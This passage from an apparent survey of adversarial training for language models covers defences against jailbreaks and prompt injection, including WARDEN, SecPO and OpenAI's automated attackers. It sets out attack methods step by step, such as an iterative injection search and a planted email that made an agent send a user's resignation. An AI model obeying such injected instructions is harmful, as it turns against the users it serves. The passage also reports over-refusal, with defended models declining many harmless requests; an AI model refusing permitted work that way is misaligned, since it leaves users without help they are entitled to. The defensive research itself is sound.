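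ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more useful but less robust, and made Llama 2 more robust with little loss of usefulness. On Llama 3.1, it reduced usefulness by 16 points and improved robustness against GCG and PAIR by about one point. These results are a weak test of the theory because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. That change alone could have made Vicuna and Mistral more useful. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1 had no clear effect on either of the two models they tried.

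### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT and MixAT average the loss over a batch of adversarial examples, so a few dangerous failures can disappear among many easy successes. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the average with a worst-case weighting. Their method, WARDEN, chooses the weights that make the total loss as high as possible, as long as they stay within a set KL divergence of equal weights. The result is the formula

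$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}$$

Here L_i is the loss on example i, r is the permitted divergence and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. An example's weight is proportional to exp(L_i/(λ+κ)), so a smaller λ puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss.

If three examples in a batch have a loss of 0.5 and the fourth has a loss of 2.5, equal weighting gives the fourth 25% of the total weight. WARDEN gives it 29% if λ + κ is 10, and 71% if λ + κ is 1. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or solves for the best λ at every step. Neither method changes how the attack generates its examples, so WARDEN works with CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

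WARDEN's largest gain was for CAPO on Mistral 7B, where it lowered the average success rate of four kinds of input from 44.1% to 20.6%. Solving for λ at each step gave the 20.6%, learning it gave about 37%, and one fixed value gave 53.6%, which is worse than CAPO without WARDEN.

Some of the other gains came with severe over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues mention one case, a CAT version of Llama 3 8B that resisted every attack but answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests. Over-refusal was worse for CAPO on Zephyr, which reduced average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1% but also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 97.5% to 47.5%.

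The tests of WARDEN used direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN (a program that evolves jailbreak prompts) and GCG. They did not include PAP, PAIR or TAP, the attacks that worked best against CAT in the experiments of Dékány and colleagues, so it is unknown whether WARDEN helps with CAT's main weakness. Putting more weight on the hardest examples may not help much if the training data contains no rephrased requests.

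### Model size and the balance of compute

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, so whether the results hold for larger models depends on how the effects of adversarial training change with size. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

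In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues found that, without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process. They were also often better at resisting a kind of attack that the training had not included.

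Howe and colleagues then compared the compute used for attack and defence. When both sides doubled their compute, the attack success rate rose. In spam detection, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. Suppose, for example, that each time the defender doubles its compute, the attacker has to multiply its own by only 2^0.8, or about 1.74. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original training compute, while the attacker needs only 256 times its original compute to keep the same success rate.

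The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but the models in the study were not that large. The comparison also counts compute for attack and defense equally, although a developer trains the model once, while an attacker who needs a new prompt for each request has to run the attack every time.

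## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, a prompt injection comes from an attacker who hides instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a file that the model reads while working for an honest user. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) to compare product reviews, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger. The request and the review both reach the model as text, so the model can mistake the attacker's instruction for the user's.

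Adversarial training suits this problem because the correct behaviour is well defined. An injected instruction doesn't change what the user asked for, so the model should answer as if the instruction were absent. Researchers who insert the instruction themselves still have the clean document, and can get the target answer by running an ordinary model on it. In other tasks, the correct output can be harder to determine. Swapping a word in a film review can change its correct label, and someone has to decide how a model should refuse a harmful request.

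Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, write this requirement as

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here x_clean is the user's request with the original document, x_inj is the same input with an instruction inserted, and π is the probability a model gives to the reply y. Training starts from the undefended model, π_undef.

This definition assumes that the agent knows which inputs to trust. Chen and colleagues put the user's request and the outside material in separate message types, and assume that an attacker cannot move text from one to the other. They exclude cases where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. The "as if absent" rule would be wrong in those cases.

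### The preference loss and its reference point

Chen and colleagues improve on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that some of them had developed. It builds each training example from two exercises in a general instruction dataset, by inserting the second exercise's instruction at the start or end of the first one's document. The undefended model's answer to the first exercise is the desirable reply y_w, and its answer to the second is the undesirable reply y_l. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes y_w more likely relative to y_l:

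$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln O_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-\ln O_{\text{undef}}(x_{\text{inj}})]\big)$$

Here O(x) is the odds of the desirable reply over the undesirable one, π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x), for either the model being trained (θ) or the undefended model. The function σ(m) is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and β is 0.1. Comparing the two models is meant to keep the one being trained from changing so much that it loses its skills. But the comparison uses the injected input, on which the undefended model tends to obey the attacker, so DPO keeps the model being trained close to the behaviour it is supposed to remove. SecPO changes only the undefended model's odds, replacing x_inj with x_clean.

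Suppose the undefended model's odds of the desirable reply over the undesirable one are 1 to 8 with the injection and 800 to 1 without it. Partway through training, the new model's odds with the injection are 1 to 1. DPO compares these odds with 1 to 8, so the value inside σ is 0.1 × ln 8, or 0.21. SecPO compares them with 800 to 1, so the value is 0.1 × ln(1/800), or −0.67. The update is proportional to σ of the negative of that value, which is 0.45 for DPO and 0.66 for SecPO, so SecPO's update is almost 50% larger.

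For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction. SecPO gives more weight to the injections that most sway the undefended model, so its effect differs from that of a higher learning rate. In a trial on fixed injections, DPO reduced the log-probability of the undesirable replies to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

### Searching for strong injections during training

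Meta-SecAlign's training injections all follow a fixed template. *LocalAlign* (2026), which describes another defence, also blames the brittleness of such methods on how they construct their training examples. Chen and colleagues use online augmentation instead, with an adapted version of PAIR:

1. Insert an instruction from another exercise into each document in the batch.
2. Ask an attacker model to propose eight versions of each injection.
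3. Run the model being trained on all of them.
4. Ask a judge model to score, from 1 to 10, how far each reply carries out the injected instruction, and to suggest improvements.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds, which makes 240 attempts per example, and keep the injection with the highest score.
6. Calculate the SecPO loss on that injection and update the model.

As in Ivgi and Berant's online training, the best attempt goes into the training data even if it failed to fool the model.

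Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs (288 GPU-hours), plus calls to commercial attacker and judge models. MixAT took 8 GPU-hours on older GPUs. Chen and colleagues then saved the injections and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, in 7 hours on eight H200s. For Qwen, this is offline augmentation, since the examples were made against a different model.

### Separating the two gains

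The next table gives attack success rates on 1,024 examples from SEP, a benchmark of requests with injected instructions. An attack counts as successful if any attempt makes the model obey the injected instruction, as judged by nine agreeing votes from three judge models. A manual check of 1,024 outputs found no errors in these judgments. The genetic attack and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example, and PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, had 10.

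| Training | Llama: genetic | Llama: TAP | Llama: PISmith | Qwen: genetic | Qwen: TAP | Qwen: PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| DPO, fixed injections (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| DPO, injections found by search | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| SecPO, injections found by search | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

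Adversarial training alone made attack success 14.5 times lower for PISmith's attack on Qwen and 1.5 to 4.1 times lower in the other cases. The new loss made it a further 2.4 to 4.6 times lower. On Llama, the two changes contributed about equally. On Qwen, the new loss contributed more against the genetic attack and TAP, and adversarial training contributed more against PISmith. These contributions might differ if the new loss were added first, but Chen and colleagues do not report how SecPO with fixed injections performs against these three attacks.

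A second experiment better isolates the effect of the training examples. Chen and colleagues replaced only the injections in the dataset for SecOPD, a different training method, with the ones their search had found. The genetic attack's success rate against Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and PISmith's fell from 9.0% to 0.4%. So the benefit of strong adversarial text does not depend on the SecPO loss.

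SecPO also protected agents that use tools, although its training data contained no examples of them. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, the genetic attack succeeded against Qwen 78.8% of the time after Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% after SecPO with the saved injections. It succeeded 11.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a difference of only two cases from SecPO. On 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark with fixed attacks, success fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. Training on text also protected Qwen against instructions written on images. An attack with 1,600 attempts succeeded at least 77% of the time after Meta-SecAlign but never after SecPO.

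Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores. The attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also did what the user had asked, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

### The test of embedding perturbations

Chen and colleagues also tried to replace the slow text search with gradient steps on embeddings. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into random gaps in each injected instruction, between two sentences or at the end. These started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". For each example, five or ten gradient steps changed them to make the undesirable reply more likely, and DPO then updated the model.

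The table shows how often fixed attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 9,160 examples, along with the model's scores on two ordinary tests, MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Every row uses DPO.

| Training | Fixed attacks | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
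| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |
| Text found by search | 2.3% | 46.2% | 82.6% |

Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time against the six embedding-space versions, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text. More steps improved security but damaged the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was not effective, and add that a real attacker supplies text rather than embedding perturbations.

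The last row suggests that fixed attacks are a poor measure of resistance to an attacker who adapts. Under fixed attacks, training on text found by search also looks slightly worse than training on fixed text (2.3% against 1.8%), yet it reduced the genetic attack's success from 89.1% to 29.2%. Chen and colleagues did not run the adaptive attacks on the embedding-space models, so it is unknown whether those models became more resistant to them too. The fall in MMLU-Pro from 46.7% to 25.9% is a stronger objection, but it applies to only one of the six versions, and the versions with five steps lost little.

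The test also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and one loss, which Chen and colleagues themselves criticise for keeping the model close to insecure behaviour. They did not combine embedding perturbations with SecPO.

Embedding-space training had helped against jailbreaks under quite different conditions. CAT shifts the embeddings of the harmful request, whereas here the attacker's words were unchanged and the extra embeddings acted more like a GCG string. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, while every example here contained an injection, which may explain some of the lost ability. MixAT's large gains came from shifting the embeddings of text that a language model had already rephrased, and its tests used attacks that adapt to the model.

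The missing experiment is therefore to apply MixAT's combination to injections. Researchers could shift the embeddings of the injections that Chen and colleagues released, train with SecPO, and run the three adaptive attacks. They could do this without searching for new adversarial text during training.

### What developers report

OpenAI published two successful results from adversarial training against prompt injection in 2026, but did not release everything needed to repeat them. Chen and colleagues nevertheless wrote later that no one in the literature had reported such success.

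In December 2025, OpenAI described using this practice for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning helps the company find and patch weaknesses. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains new agent models against its best automated attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is online augmentation, as the term is used for text classifiers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, one attack found by the automated attacker used a planted email to make the agent send the user's resignation instead of an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

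In March 2026, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on similar attacks. The paper describes training OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from the system operator, then developers, users and tools, in that order. During training, an attacker model wrote conflicting lower-priority messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program then checked whether the reply followed the higher-priority instruction, for example by not revealing a password. Such checks avoid most of the doubts about whether labels are correct that arise with synonym attacks.

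Accuracy on an internal set of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%. That set is fixed, so the perfect score warrants the same caution as Meta-SecAlign's 1.8%. In a stronger test, 127 paid participants attacked the models and could refine their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. But these tasks came from the same families as the training data and did not involve agents reading web pages.

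The training reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference also fell. Including harmless requests written to look forbidden reduced over-refusal. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, the helpfulness score on safety tests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. The attacker may change only something an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result. It trains alongside several defender models. It earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and adding more defenders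 made it look for each one's particular weakness.

In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became most robust when their attacker was also learning. A fixed attacker was less useful, even when it could test its attempts on the defender. This agrees with the IMDB results, where better search during training produced more robust classifiers.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against the trained model, and the competition's human-written attacks no longer worked. Robustness to text that imitates the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red produced the attacks used in both training and the first test, and the human-written attacks were a fixed set. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues do not report results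 for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. The main text lists over-refusal as something they measured but gives no figures for it.

OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, and outside tests offer some evidence that this helps. In figures collected by Chen and colleagues, the genetic attack on AgentDojo succeeded 86.0% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 could reason before answering in this test and GPT-5.2 could not, so this training may not explain the whole difference.

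Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* in 2025. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier work whose attackers either used only prompting or trained on narrow goals in a few settings. When Chen and colleagues ran the genetic attack on Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded in 90.0% of the 80 cases.

A low attack success rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses harmless tasks. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on DTaP, at 2.2%. But it completed only 70.0% of the harmless tasks in another benchmark, AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and needless refusals accounted for much of the shortfall.

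In both projects, OpenAI had full access to the models it was defending and could have perturbed their embeddings, but it trained on attacks that an outsider could send. The results show that text-space training can work on large commercial models, but not whether it works better than embedding-space training, because neither project compared the two.
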